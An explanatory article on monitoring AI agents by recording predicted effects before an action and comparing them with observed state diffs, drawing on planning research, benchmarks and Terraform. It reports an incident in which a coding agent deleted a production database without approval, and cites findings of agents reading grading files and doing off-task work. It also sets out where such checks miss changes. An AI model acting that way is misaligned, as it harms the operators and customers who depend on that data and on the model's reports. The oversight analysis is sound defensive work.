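# Predicting what an AI agent's action should change, and checking afterwards what it did change

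## What does it mean to check an action against its expected consequences?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands or changing records. One way to supervise an agent is to write down what an action should change before the agent takes it, then compare that prediction with what did change. A difference can be a sign of misbehaviour, but it can also arise because a command failed halfway, the prediction was poor, or another program altered the same system in the meantime. Robot planners have made such comparisons since the early 1970s to catch faults, but using them to catch misbehaviour by an AI agent is a newer idea.

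An incident from April 2026 is an example of what such a check is meant to catch. On 24 April, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working for PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes do not reach customers. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume belonged to the live production database.

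Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the provider's blog. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately. The web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, and Railway has since added that delay to the programming interface. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, first reported that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable in the user interface, and that Railway kept further copies off site. Crane announced on 27 April that the data was back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

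Nobody had approved the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, its reply, which Information Age printed, included the words "you never asked me to delete anything". The reply is weak evidence of what the agent expected when it made the call, because the model wrote it on request after the deletion. An expectation recorded before the call would have been stronger evidence. The outcome would have contradicted a record that predicted the loss of a test volume. If the record had predicted the loss of the production volume, anyone could have compared that with the task, which was a repair in staging.

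### The procedure

The *state* is everything on record about the system the agent acts on: files, database rows, settings, running services. An *effect* is one change in the state that an action causes, such as a field going from an old value to a new one. A *state diff* is the list of all differences between the state before an action and the state after it. The expectation comes from a *predictor*, which may be a person, a tool's preview, a trial run or a model, and the changes it lists are the *expected effects*. The check then runs in this order:

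1. Record the state.
2. Have the predictor list the expected effects, and store the list where the agent cannot edit it.
3. Let the agent act.
4. Record the state again.
5. Subtract the first record from the second, which gives the state diff, and compare the diff with the list.
6. Judge whatever does not match.

The list of expected changes has to exist before the action. If someone writes or revises it after seeing the outcome, it will match the outcome, and comparing the two is worthless.

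The second record should not come from the agent. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that an agent's own log holds only what the agent reports about itself, so the system of that name runs the agent in isolation and records the system calls and network traffic of every process it starts. Even an honest agent may not know what it did. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, includes tasks in which the agent's reply can be inconclusive whether or not the change took place, and it separately scores the action, the actual effect and the agent's view of the effect. Human observers have the same trouble. In the PocketOS case, one screen made it look as if the backups were gone when they still existed.

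Where the state is a set of database tables, the subtraction is simple enough to write down. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a benchmark of 224 office tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They copy every table before and after a run and compute a diff in three parts:

- Δadd = T_after ∖ T_before, the rows that exist only afterwards
- Δdel = T_before ∖ T_after, the rows that existed only before
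- Δmod = the pairs of rows (x, x′) that share a primary key, the value that identifies a row, but differ in content

As written, the first two formulas also pick up the new and the old version of every modified row, so a program has to match rows by key before it subtracts. Pysklo and colleagues start each run in a fresh, isolated environment, so they can attribute every difference to the agent. On a live system, other people and programs write to the same state, so they will have caused some of the differences.

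### The storage example

Suppose a person tells an agent to raise the storage of one database from 100 to 200 GB. The agent does so, and it also opens a firewall rule that lets outside machines connect to the database. The predictor had listed only the storage change. Write E for the expected effects and O for the observed ones:

- E = { storage: 100 GB → 200 GB }
- O = { storage: 100 GB → 200 GB, firewall rule: closed → open }
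- Unexpected effects, in O but not in E: O ∖ E = { firewall rule: closed → open }
- Missing effects, in E but not in O: E ∖ O = { }

A *mismatch* is any difference between the expected and the observed effects, whatever its cause, so there is one here. If the resize had failed and the firewall rule had still opened, the storage change would be on the missing list and there would be two. An effect consists of a place, an old value and a new value, and all three must match. If the disk had grown to 500 GB, the same field would be on both lists, because 100 → 500 was unexpected and 100 → 200 never happened.

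### What was sanctioned, what was predicted, what happened

E and O do not show which effects are permitted, so the check also needs a list of *sanctioned effects*, S, which are those that the person or rule authorising the action allows. A *deviation* is either an observed effect that is not in S or a sanctioned effect that the task required but that is missing from O. Mismatches and deviations often coincide, but either can occur without the other, as some variants of the storage task show. In each variant, the person wants the larger disk but not the firewall rule.

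| What happens | Expected (E) | Observed (O) | Mismatch | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disk grows, nothing else changes | storage | storage | no | no |
| The firewall rule opens too, and the predictor had not listed it | storage | storage, firewall | yes | yes |
| The firewall rule opens too, and the predictor had listed it | storage, firewall | storage, firewall | no | yes |
| The provider also raises the disk's speed limit, which the person permits but the predictor had not listed | storage | storage, speed limit | yes | no |

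The third row is the dangerous case because a correct prediction of a forbidden effect produces no mismatch, and a better predictor makes this case more common. At PocketOS, a perfect predictor shown the call to delete the volume would have listed the loss of the production database, and the check would have passed when the database disappeared as predicted. To catch the forbidden effect, someone has to compare E with S before the action or O with S after it.

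Mismatches in the fourth row only take up somebody's time. Innocent mismatches have many sources. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) finds that the steps between an agent issuing a call and a program receiving it can change the call. The change is "silent" when the result returned to the agent contains no error flag and no parsing or quoting error. An agent that had correctly predicted the effects of the call it wrote would then face a mismatch it didn't cause. In *PreAct* (2026), a system that replays stored programs for repeated computer tasks, a mismatch raises no suspicion. The program includes a prediction of what the screen will look like after each step, and when the live screen differs, the system switches from fast replay to a slower agent that reasons through the task.

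With a complete S, one could compare it with O directly and would not need a predictor. Pysklo and colleagues do more or less that. The assertions that come with each task describe the changes that should occur, and any other change counts as a side effect and fails the task, apart from fields such as timestamps that the task explicitly ignores. Expected and sanctioned are the same list there, which works because people and models prepared the assertions in advance for a small, closed world. Outside a benchmark, hardly anyone writes S out. Someone who asks an agent to "raise the storage to 200 GB" does not mention the speed limit, the log entry or the brief restart that may come with a resize, but would allow all of them if asked. A predictor fills that gap by listing the changes that ordinarily come with the sanctioned action. The mismatch then stands in for the deviation, and how well it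 does so depends on the predictor's accuracy and its independence from the agent.

When a storage change is on the missing list, a command may have failed or the agent may have rightly declined to go on, and the lists alone do not show which. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests how agents cope with different tool interfaces, measures whether a run reached the requested state separately from whether it followed policy. It can count an agent that safely aborts or refuses as correct even though the requested change never happened, but a duplicate or unauthorised effect invalidates the run.

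### Screening beforehand, judging afterwards

Two other methods look similar. The first is to predict or examine an action's result and block the action if it looks bad. *StateMirror* (2026) does something close to this for coding agents: it detects faulty tool calls before they run and warns the agent, which can then replace them. In a trial that blocked such calls, the agent replaced them in 78 of 79 cases. Unlike a later comparison, blocking prevents the damage. Comparing states after the PocketOS deletion would have found the loss promptly but would not have restored the data.

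However, a screen can act only on what its prediction contains. If the preview of the storage task shows only a larger disk, the screen allows the action, and the firewall change with it. Most of the work for a comparison is already done by then, because the prediction exists. Saving it and comparing it with the second record shows whether the decision to allow the action was based on accurate information.

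The second method judges the result without any prior expectation of what it should be. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations. If these aren't enough to decide, it checks earlier screenshots, and as a last resort it queries the system for information that screenshots don't show, such as file attributes. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), the verifier gets the screens before and after a single action and a description of what changed, but no list of expected changes, and decides whether the action achieved its goal.

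A verifier that judges results tends to look for success, and it can miss other things the agent did. Among runs that passed all their tests, *AgentSpy* found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, and in 7% the agent had read the files used for grading. In the storage task, a verifier that checked only whether the database now had 200 GB would pass the run. A verifier that saw the full diff would find an open firewall rule, but it would have to decide, after the task was done, whether a resize might need one. It is usually possible to think of a reason why it would. If a list of expected changes written before the action contains no firewall rule, that doesn't prove the reason false, but it does mean the rule has to be justified.

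### Execution monitoring

Early robot planning researchers called this kind of check execution monitoring. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. PLANEX did this monitoring at the Stanford Research Institute, where it controlled the robot Shakey (Williams College, *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*). Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes how it worked. Each action came with a list of facts to add to the robot's model of the world and a list to delete. Before every step, PLANEX tested whether the facts that the rest of the plan relied on were true. It could then skip a step whose result already held, repeat one that had failed, or call for a new plan, for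 instance when a door that the model showed as open turned out to be closed. It tested no other facts, so changes that the remaining steps did not depend on went unnoticed. This is reasonable when the main risk is that a robot fails to push a box, but much less so when an action could change a firewall.

Current agents still do this. The survey *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) lists VeriGUI, an agent that operates phone apps by looking at the screen, under execution monitoring. In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained it to write down the expected effect of each action and check that expectation against the next screen. They wanted to stop agents from endlessly repeating taps that do nothing because a page has not loaded or a button has moved. Their training data simulate such failures by pairing an unchanged screen with a history that lists the action as taken.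 The penalty for wrongly reporting success is four times the penalty for missing a success. On a test with planted failures, the larger of two versions chose a correct recovery action 52.5% of the time.

VeriGUI covers predicting, acting and checking, but the agent writes its own expectation, and the verdict can only be SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE. Neither verdict shows whether the action had an extra effect alongside the expected one. In the task with the open firewall rule, the verdict would be SUCCESS if the storage page showed 200 GB.

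## What must an expectation say?

The expectation in the storage example was a single line, "storage, 100 GB → 200 GB". Read strictly, it means that the disk will have 200 GB afterwards and that nothing else will change. The first part is a *postcondition*, which is what must be true after the action, and the second is a *frame condition*, which is what the action must leave unchanged. The agent that opened the firewall rule met the postcondition but broke the frame condition.

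Postconditions are short and usually easy to write, but they are harder to test when a system takes time to show a change. For this reason, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) pairs every tool action with a verifier, a program that reads the state without changing it and returns true, false or unknown. The verifier can query a database, poll a service until its responses stop changing, or pass unstructured text to a language model. Because it only reads, running it again is harmless. An incomplete verifier can pass an action that only partly succeeded, and an overly strict one can make the agent repeat an action that already worked.

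A resize on RDS, Amazon's managed database service, shows why "unknown" is needed. According to AWS's *Scaling up DB instance storage*, a resize sent from the command line waits for the next maintenance window unless the caller asks for it to be applied immediately. A verifier that checked for the new size of 200 GB one minute after the call would return "false", although nothing had gone wrong. The postcondition therefore needs to specify a time as well as a value.

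### The frame problem

Frame conditions are harder to write because an action leaves so much unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, now known as the frame problem, in 1969 for programs that use logic to reason about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object gives it the new colour and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The two rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. Ruling that out takes another rule, called a frame axiom, and M actions and N properties require almost M × N of these. A cloud account with 50 kinds of action and 200 settings would need nearly 10,000 statements like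 "resizing the disk does not change the firewall". *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same problem in ordinary software, where a programmer specifies what a procedure does.

The usual remedy is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Logicians found this hard to formalise, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, and the default has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

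A check that runs after the action has an easier job than a program that reasons in advance. It doesn't have to derive what stayed the same, because the state diff already lists everything that did not. "Nothing else changes" becomes one rule:

for every place x that is not on the list, value after(x) = value before(x)

The firewall needs no statement of its own, and nobody has to think of it beforehand.

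How well the rule works depends on what one counts as a property. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by inventing a property, calling a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Computer systems have properties like this too. A checksum over a whole configuration file changes whenever any line in it does, and so does the file's modification date. Someone has to leave such fields out of the record or put them on the list for every action.

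### Systems that react

The assumption that nothing else changes fails more seriously when one change causes another. Handling these indirect effects is called the ramification problem. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives an example in which somebody flicks a switch, a light goes out, a person runs into a chair in the dark, and the chair falls into a television set, whose implosion sets off the fire alarm. Writing every such consequence into the description of the action soon becomes impractical. If a switch belongs to n circuits, each with another switch and a bulb, a complete description of flicking that one switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, one for every combination of switch positions, which is 2,048 rules for ten circuits.

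Thielscher's solution first applies the action's direct effects and keeps the default that everything else stays the same, but only provisionally. It then applies causal rules, one at a time, until the state satisfies all known constraints. A rule might be "closing switch 1 turns on the light, provided that switch 2 is closed". The rules must run from cause to effect, because a constraint alone can allow the wrong outcome. In this circuit the light is on exactly when both switches are closed, but that would also hold if closing switch 1 made switch 2 spring open and left the light off. A predictor that has only learned which values occur together could wrongly predict that switch 2 opens.

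On RDS, the indirect effects of the resize depend on the disk type and database engine, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS DB instance storage*. AWS measures storage in gibibytes (GiB), which are slightly larger than gigabytes.

- On the older gp2 disks, the baseline speed is 3 input/output operations per second for each GiB. Going from 100 to 200 GiB therefore also raises the speed from 300 to 600.
- On the newer gp3 disks with MySQL, the baseline is 3,000 before and after.
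- On gp3 with Oracle, 200 GiB is the threshold at which RDS spreads the data over four volumes instead of one. The baseline rises from 3,000 to 12,000, and RDS moves the data to new volumes, which can take several hours and slow the database down in the meantime. A resize to 199 GiB would do none of this.

Other changes happen later. After a resize, the database's status becomes "storage-optimization", and AWS accepts no further storage changes for at least six hours. If the customer has turned on automatic scaling, AWS also increases the storage when free space runs low, so the field that the agent has to change can change without any action by the agent.

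An expectation for such a system needs a cut-off point. Thielscher informally suggests that one step should cover everything that happens until somebody can intervene. With a resize, somebody can intervene within seconds, but RDS may keep optimising for hours. So either the list must include the temporary status or the check must wait until RDS has finished.

### Effect contracts

One way to allow for indirect effects is to list the places where change is acceptable and not the exact changes. An *effect contract* is a declared list of the parts of the state that an action may change. Write C for the contract, O for the observed effects as before, and P(O) for the places those effects touch. The containment test is then:

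P(O) ⊆ C

The contract test only checks that nothing outside the contract changed. An agent that did nothing would pass, and so would an agent that grew the disk to 500 GB, since storage is in the contract. Both would fail the postcondition "storage = 200 GB", so a useful expectation contains a postcondition as well as a contract.

Suppose the database is on a gp2 disk, where a harmless resize changes the storage, the speed limit and the status. Three contracts of different width give these results:

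| Contract | Places listed | Resize alone | Resize and open firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | storage | fails on speed limit and status | fails on speed limit, status and firewall rule |
| Correct | storage, speed limit, status | passes | fails on firewall rule |
| Over-wide | every setting of the database and its network | passes | passes |

The narrow contract catches the firewall rule, but it also raises an alarm at every legitimate resize. Operators who see the same alarm each time will stop reading its details, and the firewall rule appears in those details. The over-wide contract never raises an alarm, so its fault is hard to notice. Contracts will tend to widen over time, because each false alarm gives someone a reason to add an entry, but an unnecessary entry causes no trouble that would prompt anyone to remove it.

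*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds the containment test into a system for agents that modify their own prompts, tools and settings. A model proposes the contract, and if it doesn't, a compiler infers one from the operations in the modification. Because the contract may be incomplete, the system measures the effects independently by comparing snapshots from before and after and adding any effects shown in the execution trace. It rejects the modification if any measured effect lies outside the contract. The trace is useful because comparing snapshots can't reveal a file that an action created and then deleted.

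To test this, Sah and colleagues took 300 modifications and wrote contracts that each omitted at least one part of the state that the modification changed. The system caught all 300. It raised no false alarms on 300 matching complete contracts, or in 300 further runs in which only incidental details such as timestamps and thread numbers varied. Zero false alarms in 300 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Every omitted effect was of a kind that the system already recorded, so the detection result shows only that the system can check the changes it records against a contract. Sah and colleagues limit the result to the state they model, which excludes outside processes and network state beyond the agent's own setup. If the firewall in the storage example belonged to a service outside that state, the open rule might appear in neither the snapshots nor the trace, and the resize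 would then pass.

The system's main purpose is to undo modifications. Of 197 modifications that improved the agent but failed the recovery test, guided repair fixed none with the original set of recovery operations and 180 with a larger set. In a separate comparison, restoring saved copies of only the affected values did better, undoing all 300 modifications against 243 when a later change had touched a different part of the state.

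Sah and colleagues argue that an overly wide contract also has a drawback, because it enlarges the part of the state that recovery must restore under rules specific to each type. But their own definition requires everything outside the contract to return to exactly its earlier value, which seems at least as demanding. Declaring too much therefore probably has little drawback even in their system, and it has none under a plain containment test, so somebody has to review the contract's width separately.

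### Declaring effects tool by tool

Much of a contract is the same every time an agent uses a given tool, so it is cheaper to describe the tool once. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools into four classes and attach a rule of conduct to each:

| Class | What a call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes from its arguments and touches no state | turn "next Friday" into a date | no need to call if the value is known |
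| Read | looks at the state without changing it | list emails | do not repeat unless something was written in between |
| Write | makes a change that someone can correct later | move a calendar event | read the state first |
| Destructive | makes a change that nobody can take back | send an email, delete an event | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Whether an action is classed as write or destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. Each tool also has a flag for *idempotence*, meaning that calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Moving an event to Tuesday is idempotent, but sending an email is not.

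These classes are a poor guide to whether someone approved an effect. The resize that the person asked for is arguably destructive, because AWS does not let customers shrink a disk after enlarging it. Opening the firewall rule is an ordinary write because the agent can undo it, at least if nobody has connected in the meantime.

The most useful part of the declaration for a containment test is the *footprint*, a pattern for the resources that a tool reads and writes. In Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office, the tool for changing a calendar event has the footprint `event:{event_id}`. Filling in the event's number gives an effect contract for that call. If the number is not yet known, the pattern becomes a wildcard and the contract covers every event. Each tool needs only a class, a flag and a footprint. Many tools already have some annotations, because the Model Context Protocol, a common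 standard for connecting models to tools, lets authors mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools in which such annotations were widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

A program can also work out most of a declaration by running the tool. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, did this for the 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which models operate simulated services such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. They recorded the state before and after each call in 4,388 logged conversations with models and in the benchmark's 800 reference solutions. They also called every function from up to 40 sampled states per service, aiming for 20 successful calls each. From the diffs they derived three properties:

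- Functions that changed the state in at least one successful call count as writes, and all others as reads.
- A write counts as idempotent if an immediate repeat of the call never had any further effect.
- The footprint is the set of fields that successful calls changed.

This produced 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent. Some results were not obvious from the documentation. For example, deleting a file is idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but copying a file is not.

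Kovalenko and Redchych prefer this method partly because labelling by hand had led to mistakes. Their two examples are weak evidence of this, because the final declarations agree with both hand labels. Those labels classed the command for changing directory as a write and the command for moving a file as destructive.

Sampling is a more serious weakness, because a function may behave differently in states that nobody tried. If every trial resize of an Oracle database stayed below 200 GiB, the inferred footprint would omit the move to four volumes. The method also misses consequences that the simulator does not model. Placing an order in the simulated trading account does not reduce the balance, and contacting customer support changes nothing.

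A diff cannot show which writes are destructive, so Kovalenko, Redchych and two Claude models each labelled all the functions separately. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. On three functions, both humans disagreed with both models. Of these three, the humans counted only removing an empty directory as destructive, while the models counted only overwriting a file and filing a support ticket. The researchers then treated a function as destructive if any of the four had labelled it so, which gave 24 destructive functions. An earlier majority vote among three of the annotators had given 17.

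Adding the declarations to the function descriptions made no measurable difference to how any of eight models behaved, although the models were not instructed to use them. A checking program can compare observed changes with the declarations even if the agent ignores them.

### Who writes the expectation

The operator who gives the task, the author of the tool, a separate model and the agent could each write the expectation. They differ in what information they have, how much work writing the expectation takes, and how independent they are of the agent.

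| Writer | Knowledge | Cost | Independence from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | knows what the task is for and what is allowed, but often not the side effects | high, since every task needs a new list | full |
| Tool author | knows the side effects, but not the task | low, since one declaration serves every call | full, but the operator must trust the author |
| Separate model | can read both the request and the documentation, but may misjudge either | one or more model calls per action | partial, since it may make the same errors as the agent |
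| Agent | has the most detailed view of its own plan | almost nothing | none |

Trusting tool authors is a practical problem because they can be careless or dishonest. Under the Model Context Protocol, annotations are only advice, and clients should not base security decisions on them, as Kovalenko and Redchych note. Running a tool in a test environment is one way to find out whether its author was careless or dishonest.

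Their labelling exercise also gives a little evidence about how independent a separate model is. The two Claude models agreed on 48 of the 49 writes, while the two researchers agreed on 43. Models from one company may simply be better at applying a definition consistently. But an agent and a separate model from the same company may also share a wrong idea of what a resize requires.

An agent that writes its own expectation can make it so loose that nothing violates it. Sah and colleagues limit this by finalizing the modification before the model revises the contract and by measuring the effects independently. This stops the model from hiding an effect by leaving it out of the contract, but the model can still declare an effect that nobody wanted.

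Combining writers helps, but a contract for a single call catches different errors from a contract for the whole task. Suppose the tool authors have declared footprints, and a program turns each call into a contract. The agent calls the resize tool, which changes the storage, speed limit and status. It then calls the firewall tool, though nobody asked it to, and the firewall rule changes. Both calls pass because each tool made only its declared changes. Contracts for single calls catch tools that do more than their authors declared, such as a resize command that also opens the firewall. Catching a call that nobody asked for requires a contract derived from the task.

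Each conversation in the Berkeley benchmark comes with a reference list of the calls that solve it, so Kovalenko and Redchych can count a destructive call beyond that list as collateral. On the benchmark's basic set of 200 conversations, the model with the best official score, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, passed 77.0%. When collateral calls and duplicate writes also counted as failures, it passed 62.5%. The official test missed these failures because it compares only the final state after each turn and the results the calls returned. An operator who wants the same protection for the storage task only needs to state that the task covers this database's storage and no network settings. The tool's declaration can supply the rest of the contract, so the operator does not need to know about disk types or volume counts.

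## How far can dry runs and infrastructure plans be trusted?

Some tools can predict their own effects. In a *dry run*, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. An *infrastructure plan* is a tool's computed list of the cloud resources it will create, change, replace or destroy. Both come from the tool's own code, so they include technical consequences that an operator might not know about, and they take almost no effort to produce. Their main weakness is that they list only effects the tool itself would cause, on objects it tracks, and they describe the system as it was when they were generated.

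### From configuration to plan

The most widely used infrastructure plans come from Terraform, a program made by HashiCorp. Users write text files, called the configuration, that describe the infrastructure they want, and Terraform changes the cloud to match. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how it gets from one to the other:

1. Terraform reads the current settings of the objects it manages. It does this through a *provider*, a plug-in that translates between Terraform and a particular cloud service.
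2. It compares those settings with the configuration.
3. It lists the actions that would remove the differences: creating an object, updating it in place, replacing it or destroying it.
4. If the user asks, it saves the list to a file.
5. When the user runs `terraform apply`, it carries out the actions and records the results in its state file, which covers only the objects that Terraform manages.

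Suppose the database in the storage example is one of those objects. The agent changes one number in the configuration, and the core of the plan is:

```
~ allocated_storage = 100 -> 200
Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances* describes the same change at a smaller size, from 5 to 10 GB. Its plan also shows that 49 other database attributes will stay unchanged. It therefore contains both a postcondition and a frame condition, although the frame condition covers only attributes the provider tracks. The plan omits the temporary "storage-optimization" status that follows a resize.

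If the agent also opens the firewall rule in the configuration, the plan lists that change too. The change is then expected, so a later search for mismatches will not catch it. Before Terraform applies the plan, a program can compare it with what the operator allowed, because Terraform can export the plan as machine-readable data showing each resource's values before and after the change. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the company's policy tool, Sentinel, checks the planned values against policies. A policy that forbids storage tasks from changing network settings would stop this plan.

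Plans are particularly useful when a small edit has a large effect. In the forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user added the line `storage_encrypted = true` to encrypt an existing database. The plan showed that Terraform would destroy the database, because the provider cannot change this setting in place and creates a new database instead. By default, Terraform destroys the old object before creating the new one. Someone who predicted the effect from the edited line alone could easily miss this.

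The user had also set `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the object, so the database was safe. But the setting is part of the object's entry in the configuration, and HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that it gives no protection if someone removes the whole entry. An agent that can edit the configuration can therefore delete the safeguard and the database together.

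### Unknown values and stale plans

A plan cannot give values that the cloud service has yet to choose, such as the identifier of a new server, so Terraform prints "known after apply" in their place. In a later check, an unknown value works like an entry in an effect contract, since it allows a change in that place without giving the result. For example, if a firewall rule admits traffic from the address of a server that Terraform has not yet created, the plan shows the rule but not the address.

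Unknown values can also make a plan list changes that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes when the apply made only one. Terraform had to reread some data during the apply, so the plan listed a likely change to a resource that used the data, but the data turned out to be the same. A simple comparison of the plan with the result would report a missing effect, although nothing had gone wrong.

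A plan can also go out of date before it is applied. HashiCorp calls a plan that the user does not save "speculative", and warns that other changes to the system may alter its effect. A saved plan is a better record of the expected changes, because Terraform carries out only the actions in the file. But Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for approval, so any review has to happen earlier. The file can also contain passwords in plain text, so whoever keeps it as evidence has to protect it.

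Terraform rejects a saved plan as stale if the state file has changed since the plan was made. In *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, kansberry asked how Terraform decides this. According to the reply, each new version of the state file gets a higher serial number, and a second field, the lineage, identifies the series of versions it belongs to. The plan file stores both values, and both must match the latest version of the state file when the user applies the plan.

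This test does not check the actual state of the cloud. If a colleague changes the firewall in the AWS web console an hour after the agent saved its plan, the serial number stays the same and Terraform accepts the plan. Terraform can also reject a plan that is still accurate, because the number goes up when the colleague uses Terraform to change an unrelated object in the same configuration. Terraform has no command for finding out what made a plan stale. The forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing the old plan and a fresh one as text and comparing the two.

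Even a plan that is seconds old can omit changes waiting in a queue. If a caller asks RDS to apply one change immediately rather than in the next maintenance window, RDS also applies everything else in the queue, according to AWS's *Using the schedule modifications setting*. Suppose a colleague has queued a database software upgrade for Sunday night, and on Thursday the agent resizes the disk immediately. The upgrade then happens on Thursday too, possibly with downtime. The plan would probably list only the storage change, because the provider reads the settings currently in force.

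### Terraform's own comparison

Terraform also compares expected with observed values after each change. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* gives the rules, which apply to every attribute of a planned resource:

- If the plan gave a known value, the result must be identical.
- If the plan left the value unknown, the result can be any value of the right type.

Terraform computes the plan for each resource twice, once before the user approves it and again during the apply, when the results of earlier steps are available. The second plan may fill in unknown values but may not alter known ones. The provider then makes the change and returns the resource's new values. If any of these differs from a known value in the plan, Terraform reports the error "Provider produced inconsistent result after apply".

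A developer with the user name abdulelrahwan described such a case on HashiCorp's forum. The configuration set a field called `maximum` to 5, but other settings required it to be at least 12, so the service behind the provider used 12. Terraform reported the change from 5 to 12 as a bug in the provider. The developer considered the result acceptable and did not want to copy the service's rule into the provider, because the rule could change.

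The provider could not plan 12 from the start either, because a plan may not replace a value the user wrote. The reply suggested that the provider either reject 5 with an error during planning or have separate fields for the requested and actual maximums. With separate fields, the plan could leave the actual maximum unknown until the apply, and the mismatch would disappear because the plan would predict less.

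RDS can change a requested value in a similar way. For several database engines, AWS rounds any storage increase of less than 10% up to 10%, so a request to go from 100 to 105 GiB results in 110 GiB.

Other errors of this kind come from delays. A cloud service may report success before a new object is visible everywhere, and the provider then fails to find the object. HashiCorp gives the example of a network access rule, a kind of firewall rule, that was reported as "present, but now absent". Some providers, but not all, try again after a pause. If this message appeared for the firewall rule in the storage example, the rule might well be open.

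Terraform's comparison of planned and reported results is not good evidence about an agent's behaviour. The provider makes the prediction, carries out the change and reports the result, so the comparison mainly tests whether the provider is consistent with itself. A provider that returned the planned disk size, "200", without checking the disk would pass. If the service returns the same value in a different form, such as text with different spacing, the rules even require the provider to return the form the user wrote. The comparison also covers only resources in the plan, so it raises no error if the agent opens the firewall with a separate command while Terraform resizes the disk.

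The absence of an error also doesn't show that the values matched. HashiCorp designed its older software kit for writing providers before Terraform 0.12 introduced many of the rules. When a provider built with that kit breaks the rules, Terraform by default only writes a warning to a log, as HashiCorp's *Resources* explains, and most users have logging turned off. If another resource uses the inconsistent value, the error appears for that resource instead, and users may report it to the wrong developers. The newer kit always raises the errors, and developers using the older one can turn them on for individual resources.

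Terraform can report a successful apply before the change has taken effect. In HashiCorp's storage tutorial, it reported "Apply complete" with one resource changed, although AWS had only queued the resize. Running `terraform plan` again still listed the change from 5 to 10 GB. Once the resize had taken effect, the plan listed no changes.

A second plan is therefore a better check than the message from the apply. A script can run this check because Terraform can return a different exit code when changes remain. But the second plan compares the cloud with the configuration, not with the operator's request. If the agent has written the firewall rule into the configuration, the plan will find no changes, even if the operator didn't ask for the rule.

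### Drift

*Drift* is a difference between the live system and the configuration that arises when someone changes the system without Terraform and does not copy the change back into the configuration. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, report from interviews with a major cloud provider that engineers make changes outside Terraform to fix urgent faults, experiment with settings or turn on extra logging.

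Terraform normally plans to reverse a change made outside it, which could produce the storage example without any bad intent by the agent. Suppose the configuration has the firewall rule open. During an attack, an engineer closes it in the AWS console and forgets to update the configuration. A week later, the agent edits the storage size and creates a plan, which lists both the resize and a firewall change from closed to open. If the agent applies the plan, the firewall opens as predicted, though nobody asked for that. Since version 0.15.4, Terraform has notified users of such outside changes; earlier versions silently updated the state file, according to IBM's *New Feature*. A reviewer may therefore see why the firewall is in the plan, but still has to notice that the change isn't part of the task.

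Drift can also come from the cloud service, such as when automatic scaling on RDS enlarges a disk. If the configuration still contained the old size, Terraform could propose to shrink the disk, which AWS does not allow. Users can set Terraform to ignore the size field, but it then proposes no updates to that field. It would not carry out the requested resize, or correct the size if an agent had enlarged the disk to 500 GB by other means.

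Terraform finds drift only in objects that it manages. Yang and colleagues give the example of a subnet, a section of a network, that someone creates by hand. Terraform does not detect it, and would also miss a firewall rule that the agent created as a separate object from the command line.

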